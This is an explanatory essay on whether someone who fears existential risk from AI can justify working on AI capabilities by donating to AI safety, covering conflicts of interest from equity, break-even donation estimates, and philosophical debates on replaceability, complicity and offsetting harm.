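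Equity can also affect how people judge their employer. When Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to work on the character of its Claude models, a commenter asked why he would accept shares, arguing that someone who helps assess whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. Shares can bias how an employee reads the evidence, and even an employee who reads it correctly may prefer the choice that makes them more money. Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly so he could donate and partly for security and family, and to reconsider once he knew the job better.

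An Anthropic employee who held shares, and had pledged half of them to charity, was less worried. The employee had never noticed the shares affecting the decision to argue inside the company for things that would cost it money. Another commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to be convinced, but thought other pressures were far stronger, including friends at work, a secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being an insider.

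If the employee is right about those pressures, refusing the shares would remove only a small part of the bias. One participant concluded that staff should refuse them anyway and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the influence of colleagues. Carlsmith's precautions were to stay in touch with people who hold different views of AI and to secure the freedom to keep writing about it. Unlike a 22-year-old, he had also published his views on the risks over several years before he joined, so he and others can check his current statements against that record to see whether his views have drifted.

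The graduate is unlikely to decide whether a model is safe to release, so her shares mainly affect whether she leaves. If she has pledged to donate some of them, she personally gives up less by leaving, but her chosen charities would still lose their part. Someone who joined partly to give may find that loss just as hard to accept.

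## Estimating the break-even donation

The graduate can compare her donations with the harm of speeding up AI by expressing both as changes in the probability of an existential catastrophe. Let *A* be her acceleration per year of work, measured in years, *r* the probability that each year of acceleration adds, and *e* the reduction in that probability per dollar donated. A year of work adds *A* × *r* to the risk, and a donation of *D* dollars removes *D* × *e*. The two are equal when she donates

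*D*\* = *A* × *r* / *e*.

This break-even donation is the extra amount she has to give each year because she took the AI job. If it is $80,000, and she would have given $50,000 a year while working at the payments company, she has to give $130,000 a year in the AI job. The formula leaves out her skills, which need a separate term.

If we use the 42 minutes a year (0.00008 years) from the earlier example and *r* is 1 percentage point, each year of work adds 0.00008 × 0.01, or 8 in 10 million, to the risk. A reduction of 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, is 125 times as large, so she breaks even by donating 1/125 of what that reduction costs.

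| What donations buy (illustrative) | Break-even donation per year |
|---|---|
| $100 million reduces the risk by 0.01 points | $800,000 |
| $10 million reduces the risk by 0.01 points | $80,000 |
| $10 million reduces the risk by 1 point | $800 |

Doubling *A* or *r* doubles the break-even donation and doubling *e* halves it, so the input with the widest range matters most. In the middle row, varying *A* from 4 minutes to an hour moves the break-even donation from about $8,000 to $114,000. Varying *r* from 0.7 points to Greenblatt's 20 moves it from $56,000 to $1.6 million. The rows differ only in *e*, whose largest value is 1,000 times its smallest.

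The best-paid engineer in the earlier comparison could give an extra $249,000 a year, including her employer's match. She would break even if reducing the risk by 0.01 points costs no more than about $31 million. For the engineer who gives 10% of her pay, and so an extra $85,000, the limit is $10.6 million. The engineer at the mid-level AI company would give $35,000 less than the dentist, so she can't break even through donations, however little it costs to reduce the risk.

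### A charge of $45,000 per researcher

One effective altruist tried to work out online how much each AI researcher would owe for their share of the existential risk from AI. They started from an estimate that $10 million of extra funding could solve 1% of the risk, so solving all of it would cost $1 billion. If the world's 20,000 AI researchers were solely responsible for the risk, each would owe about $45,000 a year. The industry could also cover this by funding one safety researcher, at $100,000, for every two capabilities researchers.

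The division is slightly off, since $1 billion divided by 20,000 is $50,000. The larger error is applying the charge every year. The $1 billion was meant to be the one-time cost of removing the whole risk, but researchers who paid this charge for 20 years would pay $18 billion in total.

The 1% came from a 2017 profile of the problem by Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. The field spent about $10 million a year at the time, and the profile estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%. 80,000 Hours put that risk between 1% and 10%, so the extra $10 million would buy a reduction of 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. On that reading, the graduate's break-even donation is between $8,000 and $80,000. Reading the 1% as a full percentage point instead gives the $800 in the table.

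Wiblin was also describing a single doubling. If each later doubling removed another 1% of the remaining risk, going from $10 million to $1 billion would take nearly seven doublings and remove about 6.5% of the risk. AI safety funding for 2026 is about $1.85 billion, so doubling it would cost another $1.85 billion. If the total risk is 10%, that would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, at $185 million per 0.01 points, and the graduate would have to give $1.5 million a year to break even. The 2017 price is clearly out of date, although a rule of thumb for a field of fewer than 100 people may not hold for one of more than a thousand.

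The profile doesn't specify how long the doubled effort has to last, which matters as much as the percentage. 80,000 Hours later estimated that another $100 million a year would cut the risk from AI by 1%. A donor who tried to use that figure assumed 30 years of spending and a 1% relative cut in a 10% risk, which gives $300 million per 0.01 percentage points. Someone who assumed one year of spending and a cut of a full percentage point would get $1 million per 0.01 percentage points from the same estimate.

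### Other prices for a reduction in risk

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, reviewed such figures for the charity evaluator SoGive in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* and proposed three thresholds. The most demanding is $5.4 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Sempere got this figure by dividing the $3 billion to $15 billion that donors concerned with existential risk seemed to have by a total risk of 7% to 30%. At that price, the donors' money would be just enough to remove the risk entirely. The figure is a target for an excellent grant, and Sempere doesn't claim that grants usually meet it.

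The weakest threshold is about $3 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of risk removed. Sempere derived it by imagining a project that employed 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and cut the risk from 100% to zero. A charity that needs more than $3 billion for the same reduction is less cost-effective than this project would be, which is a good reason not to fund it.

The remaining threshold, and the most useful one for the graduate, is the price of ordinary technical safety research. Sempere guessed that the AI safety community had so far reduced existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and that it consisted of 300 to 10,000 people who had each worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year. These guesses give a median price of $26.7 million per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction, with a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion. Most of the spread comes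 from the guess about how much the community has reduced risk, which nobody has measured. SoGive's editor suspected that the community had achieved more than Sempere guessed, with fewer people.

Funders also set bars, the highest prices they are willing to pay for a given reduction in risk. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses the median of a collection of these bars, a risk reduction of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar, or about $460 million per 0.01 percentage points. In a 2021 discussion, one researcher was comfortable paying $100 million for a 0.01-point reduction but leaned against paying $1 billion. Since a bar marks the worst acceptable grant, the average grant should cost less for the same reduction.

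A few opportunities look much cheaper. One estimate concerned donations to Alex Bores, who sponsored an AI safety law in New York and then ran for Congress. It assumed that $85,000 to $105,000 would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that his victory would reduce existential risk by 0.02 points. That is $4 million to $5 million per 0.01 points of risk reduction. However, campaign finance law limits how much one person can give to a candidate, so the graduate could spend only a small part of her money this way. The 0.02 points is also a guess about what one new member of Congress could do.

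*Introducing Impact List* describes a website that ranks philanthropists by the estimated effect of their donations and counts donations to AI capabilities as harmful. Language models do much of the research behind its estimates. A commenter quoted the site's estimate that donations to AI safety reduce existential risk by one in a million per $1.2 million, or 0.01 percentage points per $120 million.

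| Price of reducing the risk | Per 0.01 points | Break-even donation per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bores campaign | $4–5 million | $32,000–40,000 |
| Sempere's target for excellent grants | $5.4 million | $43,000 |
| Sempere's median for technical safety research | $26.7 million | $214,000 |
| Impact List | $120 million | $960,000 |
| The 2017 rule at 2026 funding | $185 million | $1.5 million |
| Median of funders' bars | $460 million | $3.7 million |
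| Sempere's ceiling | $3 billion | $24 million |

The first two rows are bargains, and the last two are the worst deals a funder should consider. A fair guess for an ordinary donation in 2026 is between $25 million and $200 million. With *r* at 1 point, that puts the break-even donation between $200,000 and $1.6 million, so even the $249,000 engineer only just reaches the bottom of the range. Her position is much better if *A* is smaller. If AI systems already do the work of another 45,000 researchers, *A* falls from 42 minutes to about four, and the range falls to between $20,000 and $160,000.

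The formula uses the price of reducing risk, which can be much lower than the value of reducing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, avoiding 0.01 percentage points of risk would be worth $340 billion. If the graduate used that value as the price, she would conclude that she had to donate $2.7 billion a year. Jones's figure helps a government decide how much to spend in total, but the graduate needs to know how much risk reduction her money can buy. Sempere illustrates the difference with a pair of headphones, which might be worth $6,000 to someone who can get an excellent pair for less than $500.

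These figures also need checking. Sempere's review repeats default settings from a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. The review converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per 0.01 points, but 0.6 is 60 times 0.01, and dividing the spending by 60 gives $133 million to $333 million.

### Offsetting a subscription

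*How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, by Michael Dickens, who donates to AI safety and pays for the chatbot Claude, estimates how much a customer would have to donate to offset the harm of a subscription. Dickens reasoned that a dollar of revenue raises an AI company's valuation by about $7, the usual ratio for a startup, although investors had recently valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue. Companies tend to raise 5% to 20% of their valuation as new capital, so the dollar leads to roughly 70 cents of extra spending. The customer's share of the harm is that extra spending divided by the frontier companies' total spending for the year, which Dickens put at $66 billion for 2026.

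The last input is the cost of cancelling all the harm the companies do. Dickens assumed that AI safety groups spent $30 million to $100 million a year and that 10 to 100 times as much would be enough, which makes $300 million to $10 billion. The model's mean answer is $0.87 in donations for each dollar of subscription, and its median is $0.06. (The middle values of the ranges in the text multiply out to about $0.02, so the model itself must use somewhat different inputs.)

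The mean is so much higher than the median because the model multiplies several uncertain numbers, each of which could be many times larger than its middle value but can't fall below zero. Suppose three independent inputs are each equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. The median of their product is 1. The mean of each input is 3.7, so the mean of the product is about 51, nearly all of which comes from the cases where two or three inputs are high.

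Dickens prefers the mean because a small chance of doing great harm should count. That is right for the harm itself, but averaging the cost of offsetting it overstates the break-even donation. Suppose a $10 million donation is equally likely to reduce the risk by 0.01 points or by 0.0001 points. The price per 0.01 points is either $10 million or $1 billion, for an average of $505 million. But the donation reduces the risk by 0.00505 points on average, which works out to about $20 million per 0.01 points. A donor who wants the expected good to equal the expected harm should use the $20 million figure. By the same reasoning, the customer's break-even donation in Dickens's model is below $0.87.

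The graduate's break-even donation varies enormously with the choice of average. In Sempere's model of technical safety research, the mean price per 0.01 points is $94 billion, because it includes cases in which the research has achieved almost nothing. At that price, she would break even by donating $750 million a year. The mean reduction per dollar implies a price of only $7.4 million, which lowers the break-even donation to $59,000 a year. The second figure is the correct one if she accepts the model, but it depends heavily on the cases in which the safety community has already done a great deal of good. If she doubts those cases, the median figure of $214,000 is safer to use.

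Dickens admits to having no idea what it would cost to offset the companies' harm, and the assumed range looks too low given recent funding. The $1.85 billion going to AI safety in 2026 falls well inside it. If the range were right, safety groups might already be offsetting all the harm AI companies do, which few people who worry about AI would accept.

The method has the advantage that the graduate can use it without estimating *r*. If cancelling a year of the industry's harm costs $300 million to $10 billion, and she adds 0.00008 of a year's progress, her share of the cost is between $24,000 and $800,000. The uncertainty about *r* remains, though, because anyone who guesses the cost of cancelling the harm must have some idea of how large the harm is.

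Dickens decided to give $1 for every $1 spent on Claude, about $240 a year, but remained unsure whether offsetting is morally sound. An earlier post, *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, used the same ratio and acknowledged that there was no principled reason for it.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

People often use average figures in place of marginal ones. If each doubling of funding since 2017 had removed 1% of the risk, the average dollar spent since then would have done about five times as much good as one more dollar does now. The marginal harm is λ times the average harm, or 40% of it in the example. Someone who uses the marginal figure for her acceleration and the average one for her donations makes the AI job look about five times better than it is. Impact List doesn't yet distinguish between average and marginal figures.

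The same harm can also be counted more than once. Suppose an engineer and an investor are both essential to an advance that adds 10 in a million to the risk. Each has a marginal effect of 10, so if both offset it in full, their donations offset 20 in total. The full 10 is still the right number for the engineer's own decision. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, could be used to divide the responsibility fairly, and would assign 5 to each. Sempere suggests approximating it by reducing estimates in proportion to the number of people an outcome needs.

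It is most important to count blame for speeding up AI and credit for safety work in the same way. A successful safety project also needs donors, researchers and a founder. If the graduate accepts all the blame for the engineer's advance but claims only a tenth of the credit for a project that would have failed without her money, her break-even donation will be ten times too high. The calculation that produced $45,000 had a different fault: it assigned all the blame to researchers and none to investors, chipmakers and customers.

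Workers' marginal effects can also add up to less than the total progress. With λ at 0.4, the effects of all 5,000 workers add up to 0.4 years of progress per year. If they all gave the break-even donation, they would offset only 40% of the harm from each year's progress.

Donors are likely to overestimate *e* even when they aren't biased towards any charity. Imagine ten safety groups that all need $100 million to reduce the risk by 0.01 points, and a donor whose estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of three in either direction. The group that looks best will typically seem to need about $40 million. If the graduate picks it and gives $320,000, she will think she has broken even, but she will have covered only 40% of the harm. This error grows with the uncertainty of the estimates, which is extreme in AI safety.

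Another mistake is to take *r* from a pessimist and *e* from an optimist. Someone who thinks the total risk is 40% will usually expect both delay and safety research to reduce it by more percentage points than someone who thinks it is 4%. If *r* and *e* both rise in proportion to the total risk, the break-even donation doesn't change, so two people who disagree widely about the likelihood of a catastrophe could still agree on how much an engineer should give.

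The sign of *r* is harder to deal with. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that it depends on how dangerous AI is compared with all other existential risks combined, most of which superintelligence could reduce. If the graduate thinks *r* has a 70% chance of being 2 points and a 30% chance of being −1, she should use the average, 1.1. If she thinks 1 and −1 are equally likely, the formula gives a break-even donation of zero, even though she would still be affecting the risk in a direction she doesn't know.

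She could avoid the problem by donating to groups that try to slow AI down. If a $10 million campaign delayed dangerous AI by one day (an invented figure), she could offset the 42 minutes by which her work sped up AI for about $290,000, whatever the value of *r*. If *r* were negative, the delay she paid for would do harm, but her work would have done an equal amount of good. This works only if a delay won by campaigners has the same effects as slower technical progress. A law that pushed AI research into secret military projects might have different effects.

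### Adding the value of skills

The AI job may also lead her to do more safety work later than she otherwise would. Let *S* be the reduction in risk from that extra work, divided by the number of years she spends in the AI job. The break-even donation becomes

*D*\* = (*A* × *r* − *S*) / *e*.

If *S* is larger than *A* × *r*, the result is negative, and the job is worth taking even if she donates nothing extra. To estimate *S*, she needs to know how many additional years of safety work the job leads to and how much risk each of those years removes.

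A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, so the graduate adds 0.8 microdooms for each year of capabilities work. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives three estimates of the second quantity. The simplest assumes that increasing the safety workforce from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, with everyone contributing equally. Each career then averts about 10 microdooms.

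Another version assumes diminishing returns, with risk falling by 20 percentage points once the workforce reaches 100,000. In this version, the next person to join a field of 350 averts 49 microdooms. That figure is very sensitive to the size of the field and falls to about 16 with the 1,100 people counted in 2025.

The third estimate assumes that the existing 350 people have reduced the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them achieved 90% of that reduction. The mean is 286 microdooms per person, but the median is 31, and even someone at the 90th percentile averts less than the mean. These are also averages for people already in the field, so they don't measure what one more person would add. All three estimates assume a total risk of more than 20%. A commenter on the post recalled that Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, had warned in 2011 against taking such expected values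 literally.

In the earlier plan, she works on capabilities for two years and then, if she can switch, on safety for five. If, as before, the AI job gives her a 40% chance of switching and the payments company a 30% chance, the AI job adds an expected half year of safety work. Its two years of capabilities work add 1.6 microdooms. The break-even donations below assume a five-year career and Sempere's median price of $267,000 per microdoom.

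| Microdooms averted by a five-year safety career | Averted by the extra half year | Break-even donation per year in the AI job |
|---|---|---|
| Skills ignored | 0 | $214,000 |
| 10 | 1 | $80,000 |
| 16 | 1.6 | $0 |
| 49 | 4.9 | Less than $0 |

Her skills can therefore matter more than her salary, but only if the AI job makes her more likely to switch. If her chance of switching is 30% either way, and training large models has not made her better at safety work, the figure is $214,000 again. If she averted the same total over a ten-year career, each year would be worth half as much, and so would the extra half year.

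An American undergraduate's 2026 model produces a far smaller value for a safety career. It assumes a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe, and that each doubling of all the safety research done so far cuts this risk by 5%. In the model, someone who graduates in 2029 works for 3.6 years before AGI arrives. Because they are junior, this equals 1.7 years of an average researcher's work, in a field whose total is about 15,000 researcher-years. The model counts only 30% of this work because it assumes someone else would have done the rest. The undergraduate concluded that the career does as much good as $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's charities, and that matching it would take donations of about $5.1 million a year.

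The student had attributed the 0.75% to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25% would make the career about 33 times as valuable, equivalent to about $170 million a year. The model also cited a January 2026 forecast that didn't exist. The student published a correction, warned that other numbers might be wrong too, and now endorses the result only as an example of what follows from sceptical assumptions.

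Even a correct total in GiveWell dollars wouldn't give the graduate her break-even donation, because she plans to donate to AI safety, not global health. The total has to be converted back into risk. At the model's default cost of $4,000 per life, $13.6 million saves 3,400 lives. The model counts 90 billion people at stake, most of them not yet born, so the whole career averts only about 0.04 microdooms.

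The 0.8 microdooms she adds per year far exceed the benefit of her skills, partly because the 0.8 assumes that *r* is 1 percentage point, which is more than the entire risk in the student's model. If a year's delay removed a tenth of a 0.75% risk, she would add 0.06 microdooms per year of work. The student's discounts for inexperience and replaceability should also apply to her, and they reduce this to a little under 0.01, about the same as a year of the safety career averts. On these assumptions, the extra half year of safety work would offset only about 30% of the harm from two years in capabilities, and donations would have to cover the rest.

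A commenter thought the biggest gap in the model was that safety research might do harm, for instance by making AI easier to commercialise. The student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of the field reduces the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, for an average reduction of 8%. This makes *S* a fifth smaller than if the research were certain to help. If her donations pay for the same kind of research, *e* is also a fifth smaller, and both changes increase the amount she has to give.

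## Whether donations can justify harmful work

Suppose the graduate's donations would remove more existential risk than her work would add. Consequentialists judge actions only by their effects, so they would only need to check that no other option does better. In most other moral theories, it also matters how the good and the harm come about. Hardly anyone thinks, for example, that a surgeon may kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs.

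### MacAskill's case for the harmful job

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013) that a lucrative job that does some harm can still be the best choice for an altruist. He starts with a lucrative job that does no harm. Sophie can earn $50,000 a year at a charity, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and donate $100,000 of it. The donation pays for two charity workers, whereas she would be only one. She can send it to the most effective charity she knows of, and redirect it if she changes her mind. If she turns down the charity job, someone nearly as good will probably take it, but few people in the lucrative job would donate as she does.

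MacAskill combines these points into a rough multiplier. If Sophie funds two people at a charity ten times as effective as the one she would have joined, and half of her own charity work would have happened without her, she does 40 times as much good by donating as by joining. The factor of ten doesn't apply to the graduate, who would be working for or donating to the same small set of AI safety groups, so the multiplier falls to four.

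He then extends the argument to jobs in industries such as petrochemicals, arms and parts of finance. He claims that these jobs are often better for an altruist than a harmless job with lower pay. To defend this, he has to explain why taking such a job isn't like killing the patient for organs.

One explanation is that the job may make nobody worse off. If Sophie turns down a post at a petrochemical company, another engineer takes it and the company emits just as much carbon dioxide. If she accepts, emissions stay the same and her donations help some of the people threatened by climate change. MacAskill thinks all the supposed victims would ask her to take the job if they understood this.

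The graduate doesn't quite fit this description, because she brings dangerous AI forward by a few minutes even if the runner-up is nearly as good. But extinction would kill everyone, so donations that make it less likely help the same people her work endangers. If the donations remove more risk than her work adds, everyone's chance of survival improves.

Other jobs harm people who would otherwise have been safe. A trader who speculates in wheat may make food prices less stable, and her trades will hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill argues that taking the job can still be acceptable because she doesn't intend the harm. If she does less harm than her replacement, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. If she does as much harm or more, she resembles an air force that bombs a munitions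 factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. The good then has to be much greater than the harm, so he doesn't think it would be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler also ran the factories inefficiently on purpose, so he helped the German army less than another manager would have. The graduate can hardly do the same, because an AI company hires the candidate it expects to get the most done. If she secretly worked badly, she would be deceiving her employer and risking the salary she wants to donate.

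### Whether being replaceable excuses anyone

*If you want to do the most good*, a post from the Uehiro Centre, a practical ethics centre at Oxford, objects that replaceability sets no limit on what a job may involve, since a contract killer can also say that someone else would do the job, perhaps more cruelly. MacAskill rules out such careers, partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bear them and because they would give philanthropy a bad name. The post argues that these reasons may not be enough, giving the example of Pablo Escobar, the Colombian drug lord, who built houses and schools and probably thought of himself as a national hero. It adds that donors can easily count the lives they save but not the harm they do at work, so they may wrongly believe that they do more good than harm.

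The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied in a comment on the post that contract killers directly violate people's rights, while traders contribute only indirectly to harms that we might better blame on the whole system. The post's author answered with an example in which ten killers each give the same victim a dose of poison. No single dose would kill him, but the ten together do.

This is a case of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong committed by a group or another person. Like each of the ten killers, the graduate would contribute a little to something many people do together. Suppose an eleventh killer is waiting to step in. Each of the ten could then say that refusing would have saved nobody. If that excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible for the murder. So someone who is replaceable makes less difference by taking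 part, but she is no less responsible for her part.

The comparison is unfair to AI engineers in one respect, because the killers want their victim dead, while AI companies don't aim at a catastrophe. Many of their staff think they are making one less likely. People can be complicit only in a wrong, so the charge of complicity depends on whether it is reckless to develop frontier AI the way these companies do.

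It also depends on what the worker believes. In an online argument about whether an AI job is worse than a tobacco job, one participant defended AI staff on the grounds that most don't share their critics' view of the danger, but agreed that for someone who does, a typical job at an AI company would be a worse failure of character than a tobacco job. The graduate already thinks AI could cause human extinction, so this defense doesn't apply to her.

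### George and the chemical weapons

Replaceability matters most when the replacement would do more harm. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and make more progress on the weapons. A consequentialist would normally tell George to accept.

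Pomona College's course notes *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) divide Williams's complaint into two parts. The first is that utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, holds George responsible for too much, including what the keener chemist would do. The second is that George would lose his integrity by thinking like a utilitarian. By integrity Williams meant living by one's deepest commitments, and George would have to set aside one of those commitments because of someone else's plans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, much of Williams's work is about how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values and projects.

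Consequentialists can reply that the people the weapons would kill have far more at stake than George does. Williams didn't think integrity should always take priority. In a companion case, Jim can save 19 captives by killing one who would otherwise die with them. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but objected that utilitarianism makes the choice look too easy.

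MacAskill grants that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many graduates are in a different position, because some have not yet formed a commitment as deep as George's and others have one that rests on a mistake. For example, a climate campaigner may recoil from working for a petrochemical company because such companies harm the climate, even though she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating. Friedrich Engels worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it.

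This reply works if the graduate objects to capabilities work only because it adds to existential risk. But she might be committed to not helping to build the technology, much as a pacifist might refuse to make artillery shells even if the wages would buy a lot of medicine. To call that commitment a mistake, MacAskill would have to assume that it ought to serve some further outcome, and Williams disputes that assumption.

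The case for George taking his job is also stronger, because he slows the weapons programme by keeping a keener chemist out, whereas the graduate would probably speed her employer up more than any other candidate. Even someone who thinks George should take his job would therefore need her donations to justify hers.

### Causing harm and letting it happen

The graduate adds a small risk if she takes the job, but if she declines it, she leaves in place a risk that her extra donations would have removed. Consequentialists see no difference in kind between causing a risk and failing to remove one, so they compare the sizes of the two risks. Many other people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A defender of earning to give through corporate law, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2013), considered the most serious objection to be that nobody may cause harm, even to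 bring about a significantly greater good.

The harm looks large in total but small per person. If *r* is 1 percentage point, each year of the graduate's work adds 0.8 in a million to the risk of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 6,400 deaths on average, but each person's extra risk is less than one in a million.

Many philosophers also think harm is worse when it is a means to someone's end than when it is a side effect. One test is whether the person would still achieve their end if the harm didn't happen. A contract killer doesn't get paid if the victim survives, so the death is a means. The graduate would still collect her salary if faster AI turned out to be safe, so the risk is a side effect. But the faster progress is a means, because the company pays her to produce it.

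In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, 80,000 Hours gives rough numbers for these distinctions. By default, it advises against jobs that directly cause significant harm, even if the benefits seem greater. Such a job may violate people's rights, and it can damage the worker's reputation and character. People also tend to overestimate the benefits, especially when they profit personally, and can often find a harmless job that is nearly as good. 80,000 Hours thinks even consequentialists should allow that they might be wrong about ethics, since only 24% of 931 philosophers in a survey leaned towards consequentialism.

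Even so, according to the article, a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm. It reports the impression that many people would require a benefit about 100 times as large as the harm. Those with more consequentialist views might accept 10 times, and those who put more weight on rules might require over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, 2 to 5 times may be enough. The table shows how much the graduate would have to donate each year to meet these thresholds, using Sempere's median price for reducing risk.

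| Benefit required | If she speeds up AI by 42 minutes a year | If she speeds it up by 4.2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the harm | $214,000 | $21,000 |
| 2 to 5 times the harm | $428,000–1.07 million | $43,000–107,000 |
| 10 times | $2.1 million | $214,000 |
| 100 times | $21 million | $2.1 million |
| 1,000 times | $214 million | $21 million |

The best-paid engineer in the earlier comparison, who can give an extra $249,000, meets only the first threshold if she speeds up AI by 42 minutes a year. At 4.2 minutes she meets the first three.

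When the benefit is less than 100 times the harm, 80,000 Hours also asks whether the people harmed consent, and thinks it is probably best to decline the job if they don't. Nobody has asked the world's population to consent to the risk from frontier AI. The graduate could answer that people would consent if they knew her donations made them safer overall, but she would be guessing.

Someone who earns to give in finance can be in a better position on both counts. In the article's example, a finance worker who donates $50,000 a year to a malaria charity does over 50 times as much good as harm. If the worker trades for a hedge fund, the losers are mostly wealthy investors who know the risks and chose to trade.

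### Whether a donation cancels a risk

If a donation cancelled the risk the graduate imposes, there would be no harm left to outweigh, but whether a donation can do this depends on how it relates to the harm. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson imagine a man who drops a brick over a woman's foot. He can catch the brick before it lands, which prevents the harm. He can let it land and pay her hospital bills, which compensates her. Or he can donate to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, which does nothing for her. They argue that, on standard non-consequentialist theories, dropping the brick is permissible only if he catches it. Similarly, an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside can't make up for it by paying for fire safety elsewhere.

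Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity (2021) look instead at the risk each person faces beforehand. In a later article, *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset*, they imagine a lottery in which someone draws a ball from a bag to decide who will suffer a harm. If you shake the bag first, you probably change who suffers, but you raise nobody's chance of suffering, so you impose no risk. They think the same can be true of someone who emits greenhouse gases and removes as much from the air. But someone who pollutes one river and cleans up another does impose risk, because the people downstream on the first river are now in more danger.

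John and colleagues answer with the example of a mercenary who fires into the air so that the bullets will fall on a crowd, then regrets it and throws the crowd her bulletproof vest. She has lowered each civilian's risk as much as she raised it, yet she has clearly acted wrongly. They think carbon offsetting has the same structure. Weather is so chaotic that emitting carbon in one place and removing it in another changes which people die in storms decades later. Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, agrees that offsets probably move harm from some people to others, but argues that this needn't be unjust and that we can't avoid it. *Carbon Offsetting* (2024) holds that not emitting is still morally better than emitting and offsetting, because the net result is never quite the same and isn't all that matters.

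There is less to dispute when the risk is extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so donations that reduce the risk don't protect one group at another's expense. But donating still differs from catching the brick, because the graduate's work might contribute to a catastrophe that the research she paid for does nothing to stop. She would then have helped cause everyone's deaths, even if her donations had at least offset the risk her work added.

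John and colleagues also argue that if a donation can excuse a small wrong, such as a holiday flight, some donation can excuse the arson too. Between the two lies a series of wrongs, each barely worse than the one before, with no sharp line where donations stop being an excuse. The line may instead be blurred, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap, but the graduate would still not know which side of it she was on. Like a passenger, she adds only a tiny risk for each person, but her work causes 6,400 deaths on average, while John and colleagues estimate that a return flight from London to Bangkok causes 0.0009.

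#### Removing a risk or paying others not to create one

Even if offsetting can work, it may matter what the donation pays for. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, illustrates Barry and Cullity's view with the example of a man whose motorboat releases enough toxin into a river to cause one death from cancer on average. On their view, he may go boating if he also runs a machine that removes the same amount of toxin. But he may not pay his neighbour Ned to cancel an equally harmful trip and then go boating himself. The river would end up no dirtier than if Ned had gone, but Barry and Cullity don't count preventing someone else's wrong as offsetting the risk he imposes.

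Most donations to AI safety look more like paying Ned. A research group that makes another company's models safer reduces the risk the company imposes, and a campaign to slow AI down does so even more directly. Stockpiles of protective equipment against an engineered pandemic might count as removing risk, because they would help no matter who had caused the pandemic.

Berkey finds this view too strict. Suppose it costs $100 to remove the toxin from one trip, and Ned will stay home if he is paid $50. If the boater pays Ned and spends another $50 on removing toxin, the people downstream are better off than if he had spent the $100 on removal. Berkey would allow this, as long as the boater spends at least what it would cost to remove all his own toxin. If he spent less, he would be profiting from Ned's plan to do wrong. If no machine could remove the toxin, Berkey thinks the boater shouldn't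 go boating.

There may be no such machine for AI. Even if there is, each worker would owe more on Berkey's view. He argues that people who ought to offset their emissions should pay what offsets would cost if everyone else who ought to buy them did so. If all 5,000 workers in the earlier example offset their harm, they would more than double AI safety funding. In the logarithmic model, where a dollar does half as much good when funding doubles, each of them would then owe about $510,000 a year instead of $214,000.

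Barry and Cullity also exclude from offsetting anything a person already has a duty to do. If the people downstream had hired the boater to clean the river, he couldn't count that work against his trip. So if the graduate has already promised 10% of her income to AI safety, only what she gives beyond that can offset the harm from her work.

Delay in offsetting harm is a bigger problem for AI than for carbon. Barry and Cullity calculate that if someone always offsets a year late, a lifetime of emissions takes about four hours of life from other people instead of six months, which is less than a lifetime of driving does. But if dangerous AI arrives in 2030, donations from shares that vest in 2031 will be too late to offset anything.

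A common objection to offsetting is that the donor could give the money without doing the harm. A holidaymaker who donates to offset a flight could make the same donation and not fly, so the flight only makes the world worse. This objection does not apply to the graduate, because she can make her extra donation only if she takes the job. John and colleagues doubt that such cases are offsetting, and think they are better described as choosing the lesser evil. If so, the donation doesn't cancel the harm, and the graduate still needs to show that the good is large enough to outweigh it.

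### A pledge for AI company staff

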